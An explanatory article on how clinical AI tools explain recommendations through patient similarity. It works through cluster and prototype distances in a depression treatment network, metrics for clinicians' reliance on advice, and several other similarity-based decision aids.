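# Explaining clinical AI recommendations by patient similarity: cluster distances, feature distributions and their effect on clinicians' decisions

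## Why clinicians are shown explanations, and how their effect is measured

A clinical decision support system is software that gives clinicians patient-specific predictions or recommendations when they are making a decision. Many of these systems also display an explanation, and one kind shows which past patients the current patient most resembles. For example, a doctor choosing an antidepressant enters the patient's age, symptoms and history, and the system returns three drugs ranked by probability of remission (the near-disappearance of symptoms), at 46%, 43% and 35%. A chart below the list shows that the patient is closest to "group C". The numbers are invented, but researchers have published a depression treatment model with similar displays.

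Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, trace decision support to rule-based systems of the late 1950s. A clinician can read a rule and disagree with it, but a probability of 46% doesn't show the reasoning behind it. The doctor cannot tell whether the three-point gap between the first two drugs reflects something about this patient or is noise, whether the training data included anyone similar, or whether the model took account of the side effects that made the patient stop a related drug last year. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, add that clinicians cannot investigate an unexpected result from an opaque model, and that doctors have a duty to explain their decisions to patients and to answer for bad outcomes.

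US law gives developers another reason to show explanations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a 2016 statute that exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one condition is that the software must let healthcare professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on the recommendation itself. Developers who want the exemption therefore have to show some basis, even if no one has tested whether seeing it helps clinicians make better decisions.

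### Groups, centres and distances

To place a patient near group C, the software needs groups and a measure of closeness. A cluster is a group of past patients whom an algorithm has put together because their data are similar by some measure. Suppose the algorithm uses only two features, age and severity of symptoms, each rescaled to a 0–10 range. Cluster C has three members, whose (age, severity) values are (5, 7), (6, 9) and (7, 5). Averaging each feature gives the cluster's centroid, (6, 7), which is used as its centre. No actual patient has these values, which is normal for a centroid.

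Now a new patient arrives at (5, 6). Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. The software subtracts the two points feature by feature, squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root:

distance to C = √((5 − 6)² + (6 − 7)²) = √2 ≈ 1.4

If cluster A has its centroid at (2, 2) and cluster B at (5, 9), the same calculation gives distances of 5 and 3. The patient is nearest to C. With fifty features, the calculation would be the same except that there would be fifty squared differences under the root instead of two.

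A prototype is a typical case that a model learns or selects and uses as a comparison for new patients. For cluster C, it might be the real patient at (5, 7). A neural network converts a patient's data into an internal list of numbers before it computes a prediction, and the space of these lists is called its latent space. The distance formula also works there, but the axes no longer stand for age, severity or anything else with a clinical name.

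### Four families of explanation

Feature attribution scores how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. SHAP, a common method, takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. For example, insomnia might add four percentage points and age might subtract two.

A similar-case explanation shows individual past cases that resemble the current one, usually with their outcomes. For example, it might show five earlier patients, three of whom recovered on the first drug. *The Role of XAI in Advice-Taking from a Clinical Decision Support System* (Du, Antoniadi and colleagues, 2022) compared this type of explanation with feature attribution in a study with healthcare practitioners.

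Cluster or prototype comparison compares the patient with a group or a typical case instead of with individual cases. A patient-to-cluster display, such as the chart in the antidepressant example, shows how near the patient is to each cluster, either overall or feature by feature. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues adapted a prototype-based model that estimates the age of a pregnancy from images and tested it with ten sonographers.

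A feature-distribution comparison shows how one feature's values are spread in each group, often with the current patient's value marked. The doctor might see three curves of symptom severity, one per group, and a vertical line at the patient's score of 6.

These families explain different things. An attribution score describes the model's computation, while a distribution chart describes groups of patients. Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed, so a similarity chart can be accurate about the patient and still have low fidelity. If the model ranked the drugs without using the clusters, the doctor learns that the patient is like group C but little about why the first drug ranked highest.

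Gambetti and colleagues found 31 human-centred evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians each. More than 80% used methods that researchers apply to a finished model from outside, such as SHAP or its counterparts for images. So most of the evidence on explanations in medicine comes from explanations that do not rely on patient similarity.

### What a study can measure

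A satisfaction questionnaire can show whether the doctor in the example likes the chart, but not whether the doctor understands the model. One test of understanding is to ask the doctor what the system would recommend for a different patient. Researchers can also measure whether the doctor reports trusting the system, follows its advice and chooses the right drug. The final measure is whether the patient gets better, which is the outcome that matters to the patient.

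Studies often fail to separate the different effects of an explanation. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 82 user studies and observed that most work in the field measures understanding, trust and performance without agreed definitions of these terms. Panigutti and colleagues measured several effects separately in one study. They recorded how far participants moved towards the advice, how reliable participants said the system was, whether they intended to use it, and how satisfied they were with the explanation.

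Trust, which is an attitude, needs to be carefully distinguished from reliance, which is the observable behaviour of following advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

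Clinicians' favourable questionnaire answers about explanations are weak evidence about their behaviour. In a triage study by Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, physicians remembered trusting explained advice more than unexplained advice but did not give it more weight. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found no correlation between how useful an intensive care doctor rated the explanations and how closely that doctor followed the explained advice.

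Judging whether a decision was correct requires knowing the right answer, which a later test provides for many diagnoses. Nagendran and colleagues studied sepsis treatment, where practice varies widely and no gold standard exists, so they could measure how far doctors' doses shifted but not whether the doses were right. Choosing an antidepressant poses a similar problem, because a doctor who prescribes one drug never finds out how the same patient would have responded to another.

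### Appropriate reliance

When a case has a correct answer, researchers can measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

The simplest scoring method compares the advice with the final decision. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the doctor already favoured the drug the system recommends, this method counts the case as a success even though the advice changed nothing. They instead use a procedure from research on human advisers, in which the participant makes a decision, sees the advice, and then decides again. With two options, the first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first decision and the advice agree,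 and calculate two rates from the rest. The first is how often participants who were wrong at first switched when the advice was right. The second is how often participants who were right at first kept their decision when the advice was wrong.

Schoeffer and colleagues note that people asked for a first decision may anchor on it, and that in much real work nobody commits to an answer before the software displays one. The two-step design has still become standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The choice of participants is a reason for caution, since 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

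### Weight of advice

Right and wrong are too coarse for a dose or a percentage. For these, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) describes as a common metric in the psychology of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose an intensive care doctor plans to give fluid at 100 ml an hour. The system recommends 200, and the doctor settles on 150. The weight of advice is (150 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100) = 0.5, so the doctor moved halfway to the recommendation. Staying at 100 would give 0, and adopting 200 would give 1.

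The formula is undefined when the doctor's first figure equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, small changes produce extreme scores. If the advice is 200, for example, a doctor who moves from 195 to 205 scores 2. A doctor who reacts against the same advice and drops from 100 to 80 scores −0.2. Laxar and colleagues confined the values to the range from 0 to 1, which changes that negative score to 0. Panigutti and colleagues used absolute values in the numerator and denominator, which changes it to +0.2, the same score as for a doctor who moved from 100 to 120. Neither choice is unreasonable, but two studies that both report "weight of advice" may not have measured quite the same thing.

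Averages can also be misleading when responses vary between cases. Laxar and colleagues reported that physicians moved a median of 0.33 of the way toward the AI's recommendation, but they did not move at all in 30% of cases, and the median in the other cases was about one half.

The measure also doesn't suit choices between separate options, such as which antidepressant to prescribe, because a doctor cannot move partway from one to another. For these choices, researchers count how often people switch from their first answer to the recommended one, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. Some real treatment decisions fit neither measure well. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians sometimes accepted one part of a recommendation but rejected the suggested dose.

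The larger limitation is that a high weight of advice is desirable only if the advice was good. Panigutti and colleagues deliberately used only patients for whom the algorithm was right. Moving towards the advice therefore always meant moving towards the truth, and the experiment could not have detected over-reliance.

### Why more trust need not mean better decisions

Schoeffer and colleagues consider a system that makes ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong. Each decision has two options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the correct decision. The table below uses their set-up with invented behaviour for one doctor, first without a chart and then with three possible effects of adding one.

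| Situation | Right advice followed (of 7) | Wrong advice followed (of 3) | All advice followed (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chart | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Trust rises for right and wrong advice alike | 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Trust rises and the doctor accepts every wrong recommendation | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| The doctor gets better at spotting right advice | 7 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

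In the second row the doctor follows two more recommendations than before, one right and one wrong, so accuracy stays at 7 out of 10. In the third row the extra trust lowers accuracy. In both the second and fourth rows the doctor follows 8 of the 10 recommendations, but the number of correct decisions differs by two. A study that counted only agreement with the system would miss this difference. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, a doctor who follows seven of the ten recommendations can make anywhere from four to ten correct decisions, depending on which seven. With more than two drugs to choose from, accuracy can be lower, because a doctor who rejects a wrong recommendation can still pick another wrong drug.

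Accuracy alone can mislead in the other direction. Imagine a doctor who cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. If the doctor follows a share *A* of the recommendations at random, and the system is right with probability *p*, the expected accuracy is

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*)

For a system that is right 70% of the time, following half of the advice gives 50% accuracy and following all of it gives 70%. A chart that moved a doctor from half to all without improving their judgement would therefore raise accuracy by 20 percentage points, but the doctor could never do better than the system alone. A similar effect may explain a result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

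## How a patient-to-cluster display is built: a depression treatment model

The Differential Prototypes Neural Network (DPNN) is the published depression model with displays like those in the antidepressant example. Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment selection using prototyping in latent-space with application to depression treatment*, designed it as a compromise between two ways of choosing a treatment from past data. A fully personalised model predicts how each patient would do on each drug without grouping patients. A subgrouping method sorts patients into groups and recommends one drug per group, so it loses accuracy when patients within a group differ. Psychiatrists already distinguish melancholic, atypical and anxious depression by their symptoms, but these subtypes have not predicted which antidepressant will work better for whom. The DPNN therefore learns its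 own groups while it learns to predict remission.

In *Towards Outcome-Driven Patient Subgroups*, Benrimoh, Kleinerman and colleagues (2023) trained the network on a larger dataset and turned its groups into displays for clinicians. Half of the twenty authors had worked for or held shares in Aifred Health, a Montreal company that develops decision support software for depression. An earlier Aifred model listed the five features with the most weight in each prediction, and simulation studies had suggested that clinicians trusted it more when the list seemed to fit the patient.

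### From questionnaire answers to a probability

A patient's data first enter an autoencoder, a pair of small networks. The encoder converts the patient's features into a position in the latent space, and the decoder estimates the original features from that position. If the estimates are reasonably accurate, the position has kept most of the information about the patient.

The prototype layer comes next and holds a fixed number of prototypes, each of which is a point in the latent space. The prototypes start at random positions and move during training. For each new patient, the layer calculates the distance from the patient's latent position to every prototype.

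The classification network then receives those distances, together with a code for one treatment, and outputs the probability of remission on that treatment. The whole chain is:

features → latent position → distances to the prototypes

distances + treatment → probability of remission

Suppose the network has three prototypes and a patient's distances from them are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 (invented numbers). To rank eight treatments, the software runs the classification network eight times, keeping the three distances the same and changing only the treatment code.

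The DPNN therefore computes its predictions from the patient's distances to the prototypes. In a three-prototype model, the classification network receives only those three distances, so two patients with the same distances get the same eight probabilities, even if one is 25 and the other is 70. This gives the DPNN a better claim to fidelity than a system that ranks the drugs another way and adds a similarity chart afterwards.

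The distances are the same for all eight treatments, so they cannot by themselves explain why one drug ranks above another. The ranking depends on how the classification network combines the distances with the treatment code, and this network has its own hidden layer (11 nodes in the 2021 depression experiment). A doctor who sees only the distances therefore knows some of the network's inputs but not how it used them to produce the ranking.

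### What the training objective rewards

Training adjusts the encoder, decoder, prototypes and classification network together. At each step it tries to reduce a single number, the loss, which Kleinerman and colleagues define as a weighted sum:

L = L₁ + λ₁L₂ + λ₂L₃

L₁ measures errors in predicting remission. It is the binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predicted probabilities:

L₁ = −Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

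Here *y* is 1 if the patient went into remission and 0 if not, and *p* is the predicted probability of remission on the drug the patient took. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but minimising the loss only makes sense with it.) If the patient went into remission, a prediction of 0.8 adds about 0.22 to the loss and a prediction of 0.3 adds about 1.20. Predictions for drugs the patient didn't take add nothing to the loss.

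L₂ measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the patients' features. It adds up the Euclidean distances between each patient's original data *x* and the reconstruction:

L₂ = Σ ‖*x* − decoder(encoder(*x*))‖

L₃ is the new part. The network treats each prototype as if it were a patient and predicts its probability of remission on every treatment. The result is a grid with one row per prototype and one column per treatment. Kleinerman and colleagues measure two kinds of variance in this grid. Variance within prototypes is high when the treatments in a row have very different probabilities. Variance between prototypes is high when a treatment's probability changes a lot from row to row. The formula is:

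L₃ = −[α × variance within prototypes + (1 − α) × variance between prototypes]

The minus sign means that training lowers the loss by making the variances larger. Kleinerman and colleagues give two invented grids to show why they want both kinds:

| Prototype | Grid 1: drug 1 | Drug 2 | Drug 3 | Grid 2: drug 1 | Drug 2 | Drug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
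| P2 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| P3 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The prototypes in grid 2 separate patients with good prospects from patients with poor ones, but the three drugs are within three percentage points of each other in every row. Resembling P1 would therefore suggest a good outcome for a patient but wouldn't help in choosing a drug. Grid 1 is more useful because P3 does well on drug 1, while P1 and P2 do best on drug 3. But P1 and P2 respond almost identically, so one of them is nearly redundant.

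The within-prototype variance is about 0.209 for grid 1 and 0.0004 for grid 2, and the between-prototype variance is about 0.153 for grid 1 and 0.196 for grid 2. With α at 0.95, L₃ is −0.206 for grid 1 and −0.010 for grid 2, so training strongly favours grid 1. Kleinerman and colleagues list α for the depression data as 0.95 in one place and 0.85 in another, but differences between drugs get most of the weight at either value.

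L₃ does not use patients' outcomes, so it favours large predicted differences between drugs whether or not those differences exist. Only L₁ penalises predictions that the outcomes contradict. The small weight on L₃, 0.05 or 0.06, limits the problem, but the apparent differences in how prototypes respond to treatment are still partly a result of training the network to produce them.

### The handwritten-digit network behind the design

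The prototype layer comes from *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017), which Kleinerman and colleagues cite as an inspiration. Li and colleagues wanted a network whose explanations came from its own computation instead of from a separate analysis after training. They demonstrated it on images of handwritten digits, where a network with 15 prototypes classified 99.22% of the test images correctly. Because the decoder can turn a prototype back into a picture, a user can see the particular "3" that a new digit resembled.

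Their objective also penalised prediction and reconstruction errors, but it had two more terms that the DPNN lacks. One keeps the prototypes close to real cases by penalising any prototype that is far from every training example. The other gathers the cases around the prototypes by penalising any training example that is far from all of them.

The DPNN has L₃ in place of these terms, so its objective does not directly require a prototype to lie near a real patient. A prototype could in principle sit in a part of the latent space with few or no patients, although "typical patient", the description Benrimoh and colleagues use, is a reasonable shorthand. They described each prototype to clinicians through the real patients closest to it and did not show the prototype itself.

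The digit network is also easier to inspect because it converts distances into predictions through a single layer of weights. Li and colleagues could read from those weights which prototypes counted towards which digit. The DPNN's classification network has a hidden layer, so its weights cannot be read this directly.

### Six trials, 19 features and eight treatments

Kleinerman and colleagues first tested the DPNN on 4,754 patients from five depression trials, with 26 features and six treatments. One comparison method used ordinary clustering on the visible features, then fed each patient's distances from the centroids into a separate prediction network. On the remission measure explained below, the DPNN scored 44.6% and the ordinary clustering method 41.2%, while 35.5% of all patients in the data had gone into remission. The DPNN was slightly worse than an earlier Aifred model at predicting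 who would recover, but better on the remission measure.

Benrimoh and colleagues added a Japanese trial, bringing the total to six trials and 5,438 patients aged 18 to 93. The trials had used different questionnaires, so the researchers matched questions with similar meanings and rescaled the answers. Nineteen of the original 72 features remained: age, sex, race or ethnicity, and 16 that described symptoms such as fatigue, guilt, suicidal thoughts and psychomotor agitation (restless movement). None of the 19 covered education, income or other illnesses.

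The eight treatments were five single drugs (citalopram, escitalopram, sertraline, venlafaxine and mirtazapine) and three combinations (escitalopram with bupropion, venlafaxine with mirtazapine, and mirtazapine with sertraline). All patients in the largest trial, STAR*D, took citalopram in the stage that the researchers used, and all patients in a trial of older adults took venlafaxine.

To test the predictions, the researchers divided the patients into ten parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other nine. They repeated this 50 times with different divisions. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who recovered a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

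The DPNN's AUC was about 0.67, which is modest but similar to that of other models that predict antidepressant response from symptoms and demographic data. At a 50% threshold, the three-prototype version correctly identified 44% of the patients who recovered and 73% of those who did not. Benrimoh and colleagues also tried holding back an entire trial for testing, which is a harder test because the new patients come from a different study. They could do this only for sertraline, with 114 patients, and the AUC fell to about 0.6.

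The number of prototypes had almost no effect on the AUC, which was 0.666 with three, 0.667 with four and 0.671 with five. Benrimoh and colleagues chose this range for practical reasons, expecting fewer than three groups to give little more than a split between good and poor outcomes, and more than five to be too cumbersome for a busy clinician. A doctor who sees three groups should therefore not conclude that the data contain three natural kinds of depression.

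### How the researchers estimated the gain in remission

Benrimoh and colleagues estimated that using the three-prototype model to choose treatments would raise the remission rate by 6.5 percentage points. They calculated this from the earlier trials, in which no clinician used the model, by comparing patients who happened to receive the drug the model recommended with the whole sample.

Suppose the model ranks venlafaxine first for two patients in the test set, but only one of them took venlafaxine in the trial and the other took citalopram. The researchers would keep the first patient and drop the second, whose response to venlafaxine is unknown. They did this for every patient in the test set, and 48.0% of those who remained had gone into remission, compared with 41.5% of the whole sample.

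Kleinerman and colleagues, who used the same measure in 2021, acknowledged that it is not ideal, partly because it can rest on a small subset of patients. In their data, it kept 30% to 40% of each test set. The patients it keeps may also differ from those it excludes. A STAR*D patient, for instance, can be kept only if the model ranks citalopram first. Some of the 6.5 points could therefore reflect which patients were kept rather than the preferred drug's effect. The estimate also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

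The 2023 preprint is inconsistent about the size of the gain. Its abstract and results give a relative improvement of 15.6% (6.5 divided by 41.5), but its discussion pairs the same 6.5 points with 13.5%, which is the relative improvement for the five-prototype model's 5.6-point gain. The abstract of the journal version (Benrimoh, Kleinerman and colleagues, 2024, *American Journal of Geriatric Psychiatry*) gives 6.5 points and 15.6%, so these are the figures to cite.

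The baseline is less certain. A note in the preprint gives it as 40.5% instead of 41.5%, and the remission rates of the model's three clusters, weighted by size, average about 40.7%. With a baseline of 40.5%, the gain would be 7.5 points. This one-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the method.

### The three clusters

To create the clusters, Benrimoh and colleagues retrained the three-prototype model on all 5,438 patients. They ran each patient's data through the encoder, measured the Euclidean distance to each prototype in the latent space and assigned the patient to the nearest one. They then counted how many patients in each cluster had recovered on each treatment.

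| | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,742 | 2,459 | 1,237 |
| Authors' name for the group | Moderately severe, young and fatigued | Moderate, majority female | Severe, agitated and suicidal |
| Remission rate, all treatments | 35% | 48% | 34% |
| Highest remission rate | Citalopram, 45% | Escitalopram with bupropion, 62% | Venlafaxine, 49% |
| Second highest | Venlafaxine with mirtazapine, 43% | Venlafaxine, 59% | Escitalopram, 39% |
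| Lowest | Mirtazapine, 18% | Sertraline, 36% | Mirtazapine, 15% |

These rates are observed, not predicted by the model, and are not adjusted for which trial a patient came from. Venlafaxine leads by ten points in cluster C, while the best treatment in the other clusters leads by only two or three. Benrimoh and colleagues considered the ten-point lead clinically significant and cited an earlier analysis in which venlafaxine helped more when patients had severe depression, agitation, anxiety and sexual problems.

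Clusters A and C have similar overall severity and nearly the same remission rate. Patients in A tend to be younger and more fatigued, while those in C are more agitated and have more suicidal thoughts and more loss of libido. The clusters differed significantly on every feature except guilt, but with more than 5,000 patients, even slight differences reach statistical significance.

The researchers also trained a decision tree, which sorts patients by yes-or-no questions about their features, to check whether a few simple questions could reproduce the clusters. A tree with four levels put 71.6% of patients in the right cluster, and deeper trees reached at most 80%. The visible features therefore explain well, but not completely, why a patient belongs to a cluster.

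The first question in that tree was about fatigue, but when Benrimoh and colleagues repeated the process 100 times, fatigue was not among the five features that appeared most often near the top. Race or ethnicity was the most frequent, in 65% of the trees, followed by suicidal thoughts in 54% and overall severity in 42%. Cluster C was also more ethnically diverse than the others. The researchers urged extreme caution about this finding and suspected that ethnicity was a proxy for income, education and other social factors missing from the data. The variation between runs is also a reason not to take cluster names such as "Young and fatigued" too literally, since they describe one trained model and another run might divide the patients differently.

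### Histograms of each feature

In one display, Benrimoh and colleagues compared feature distributions by drawing a histogram of each feature's values for every cluster. Rescaling had left many symptom scores as fractions, so they rounded the scores before counting how often each value occurred. The histograms show that patients in cluster A tend to be younger and that agitation scores are higher in cluster C.

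The researchers also proposed using these distributions to show where an individual patient falls. The histograms also show where the clusters overlap, which a list of averages would hide. Someone in cluster A can be older than many people in cluster C, even though cluster A is younger on average.

### The chart of closeness to each cluster

The patient-to-cluster display reduces this comparison to one score for each feature and cluster. To calculate it, Benrimoh and colleagues took a weighted average of the feature in each cluster, measured the distance from the patient's value to each average, scaled the distances to run from 0 to 1, and inverted them so that a higher score means a closer match. The patient in their example was closest to cluster C on most features.

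One common way to do the scaling is min–max scaling across the clusters:

closeness = 1 − (distance − smallest distance) ÷ (largest distance − smallest distance)

Take a patient aged 58 and suppose that the mean ages in clusters A, B and C are 35, 48 and 50. These averages are invented. The distances are 23, 10 and 8 years. The closeness scores are then:

- cluster A: 1 − (23 − 8) ÷ (23 − 8) = 0
- cluster B: 1 − (10 − 8) ÷ (23 − 8) ≈ 0.87
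- cluster C: 1 − (8 − 8) ÷ (23 − 8) = 1

A score of 1 here means only that C is the nearest of the three clusters, and the patient is still eight years older than the average member of C.

Benrimoh and colleagues do not state whether the smallest and largest distances used for scaling come from one patient's three clusters, from all patients or from all features, and they do not explain the weights in the weighted average. Other methods also fit their description, and the table below applies two of them to the same 58-year-old. One divides each distance by the largest of the three, and the other by 75 years, the full age range in the dataset.

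| Scaling method | Closeness to A | Closeness to B | Closeness to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max across the three clusters | 0 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Divide by the largest of the three distances | 0 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Divide by the age range of 75 years | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The clusters are in the same order in every row, but the patient's apparent similarity to them changes. In the first row, the patient appears to have nothing in common with cluster A and to match C perfectly. In the last row, the patient looks fairly close to all three. A doctor would need to know the method before interpreting the size of a gap.

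Benrimoh and colleagues' supplement includes another patient-to-cluster display, which shows a single overall similarity to each prototype, based on Euclidean distance in the latent space and again scaled to 0–1 and inverted. The overall chart is closer to the model's computation because the classification network uses distances in that space. The feature-by-feature chart uses cluster averages that the researchers calculated after training and that the network does not use to make predictions. The charts can therefore disagree. A patient might be closest to cluster B on most of the visible features but nearest to the prototype of cluster C in the latent space, in which case the overall chart would better reflect what the model did.

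Even the overall chart cannot show how much a prototype matters to a prediction. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype networks in medical imaging, recommends removing a prototype and checking whether the prediction changes. It lists this separately from testing whether clinicians make better decisions with the explanation, because a model can pass one test and fail the other. Neither of the two DPNN studies includes a removal test.

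### Readiness for clinical use

Benrimoh and colleagues wrote that the model was "not yet ready for clinical implementation" and needed validation in larger datasets, and a note in the abstract adds that it was not intended for clinical use. They also said that the subgroups could not be considered final, and that nobody yet knew whether a patient would stay in the same subgroup over time, for example after a treatment had failed.

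They also wrote that future work would have to determine whether the model and its visualisations help clinicians understand the results and share decision-making with patients. In 2021, Kleinerman and colleagues had already announced a plan to study how to explain the network to clinicians and how clinicians and patients perceive its results.

No such study of the DPNN's displays appears to have been published since. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of models that predict outcomes on two or more drug treatments. It includes a later network by Benrimoh's group, trained on 9,042 patients and ten treatments, but not the DPNN. Aifred Health hosts the DPNN's public code, which has not changed since August 2021, and the company's randomised trial tested another of its models.

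## Other ways of showing a clinician which patients resemble this one

The DPNN compares a patient with groups of patients, measures closeness in a latent space and uses the distances to compute its predictions. Some other designs show individual past patients instead of groups, and some measure closeness on the recorded data. Others use similarity only as background to a prediction that the software makes in another way.

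### Ten similar patients as the prediction

The most direct design uses the outcomes of similar patients as the prediction. Fang, Tan and colleagues built such a model in *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction* (2021), using the records of 10,059 patients at a public clinic in Singapore. The patients had type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, abnormal blood fats or a combination of these, but none had yet developed the eye, foot, kidney or cardiovascular complications that the model predicts. For a new patient, the software finds the ten most similar people in the database and counts how many developed a complication in the following five years. If four did, the estimated risk is 40%.

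The search covers 69 variables, including age, years with each condition, blood pressure, blood tests and the daily dose of each drug. The software rescales every variable to run from 0 to 1 and then applies weights between 1 and 10, which three clinicians agreed on:

distance = √Σ (*wᵢaᵢ* − *wᵢbᵢ*)²

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the two patients' values for variable *i*, and *wᵢ* is its weight. Disease duration in years has a weight of 10, age has 5 and the dose of a single drug has 1. The formula squares the weights along with the differences, so a clinician who gave disease duration twice the weight of age made it count four times as much in the sum.

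Fang and colleagues tested the model on 3,018 of the patients and compared it with three standard methods:

| Method | AUROC (the AUC of the previous section) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten similar patients, weighted | 0.718 | 0.697–0.739 |
| Ten similar patients, unweighted | 0.688 | 0.667–0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 0.695 | 0.672–0.718 |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.744–0.784 |
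| Support vector machine | 0.766 | 0.746–0.785 |

They describe the similarity model as comparable to all three. That is fair for logistic regression, but the other two did clearly better, with intervals that do not overlap the similarity model's.

This method is less accurate, but its explanation is the calculation itself. The doctor can count the complications in the ten records and get the same 40%. A SHAP chart for the random forest would describe a calculation that the doctor cannot repeat. The ten records do not show why the software picked them, which depends on 69 weighted differences. Some of those differences are artificial. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was missing for 76.6% of patients, partly because people without diabetes did not need the test. The researchers filled the gaps with a normal value, so any two patients without a result match perfectly on it.

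To demonstrate the software, Fang and colleagues staged a mock consultation with a 40-year-old whose diabetes was poorly controlled. Four of the ten most similar patients had developed complications. The doctor could open the record of one of the ten, a 59-year-old with almost the same HbA1c who had started insulin and avoided complications, and use this case to recommend insulin. The doctor could also show a patient who had done badly, as a warning. Although the four-in-ten figure comes from the model, the doctor chooses which patient's story to tell, and one good outcome after insulin doesn't show that insulin caused it.

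Fang and colleagues suggest that similarity models may need less scrutiny before use than other risk models, because they show what happened to similar people instead of predicting what will happen to this patient. This is hard to accept, because the doctor shows the patient the figure as information about the patient's own future, so it needs to be accurate about that. Fang and colleagues reported no evaluation by clinicians, but planned a trial at several sites to measure decision quality, satisfaction and health outcomes.

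### A reference group without a prediction

I-SHARED, a Dutch report for patients with depression and their clinicians, compares the patient with a group and makes no individual prediction. In *Development of a Cocreated Decision Aid for Patients With Depression*, Kan, Jörg and colleagues (2025) built the groups from 2,478 treatment records, using age and three scores from the OQ-45, a routine questionnaire. The scores cover distress, relationships and functioning in social roles such as work.

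Kan and colleagues grouped patients using k-means, which starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each patient to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They chose five clusters because with more, the groups were less stable and overlapped more. They also tried more complex prediction models, but preferred k-means because patients and clinicians would find it easier to interpret.

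For a new patient, the software finds the most similar cluster. It then selects the members in the same age band whose OQ-45 score improved by at least 14 points, and shows what percentage of them received each type of treatment. A reader could mistake these percentages for success rates. Suppose that, in a cluster where each patient had one treatment, 30 of the 60 patients who took medication improved, as did 14 of the 20 who had interpersonal therapy. The chart would show medication at 68% and interpersonal therapy at 32%, because 30 of the 44 improved patients took medication. But the success rates were 50% for medication and 70% for interpersonal therapy. In the real data, 46% of patients received medication and only 8% interpersonal therapy, so medication would tend to show a higher percentage even if it worked no better.

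Two patient representatives and two researchers led the design, which began with focus groups with 11 patients and interviews with seven clinicians. The patients wanted an overview of all available treatments, including those their own provider didn't offer, and preferred positively worded outcomes. The clinicians asked for charts that were easy to interpret and for results broken down by age and gender. Both patients and clinicians also wanted the tool to account for whether patients achieved their personal goals, which the existing system could not do.

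After seven patients commented on a draft, the team added a second chart showing the treatments of cluster members whose scores worsened by at least 14 points. Readers can learn more from the two charts together than from the first alone. If 68% of patients in both charts took medication, it has no visible association with getting better or worse. If 68% of the improved patients took it but only 40% of the worsened patients did, the ratio of improved to worsened patients was higher among those who took it than among those who did not. But the charts leave out everyone whose score changed by less than 14 points, and patients on different treatments may have differed from the start.

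Kan and colleagues also found that people in a current depressive episode sometimes felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. Two mental health providers piloted the tool, but the results were still forthcoming in July 2025. The only published evidence from clinicians is therefore the seven interviews about what a decision aid should contain, and there is none on how the finished report affects their choices.

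### Patients as points and paths on a map

Systemic sclerosis is an autoimmune disease that scars the skin and internal organs over many years, so a useful comparison of patients has to include how each patient's illness developed. Trottet, Schürch and colleagues (2025), in *Deep hierarchical subtyping of multi-organ systemic sclerosis trajectories*, trained a neural network on 14,060 patients and about 68,000 visits. The network turns each patient's visits into a path through a latent space and reserves some dimensions of that space for each of eight organs. Ten specialists chose the definitions of organ involvement and severity. These features make the space easier to relate to clinical terms than the DPNN's.

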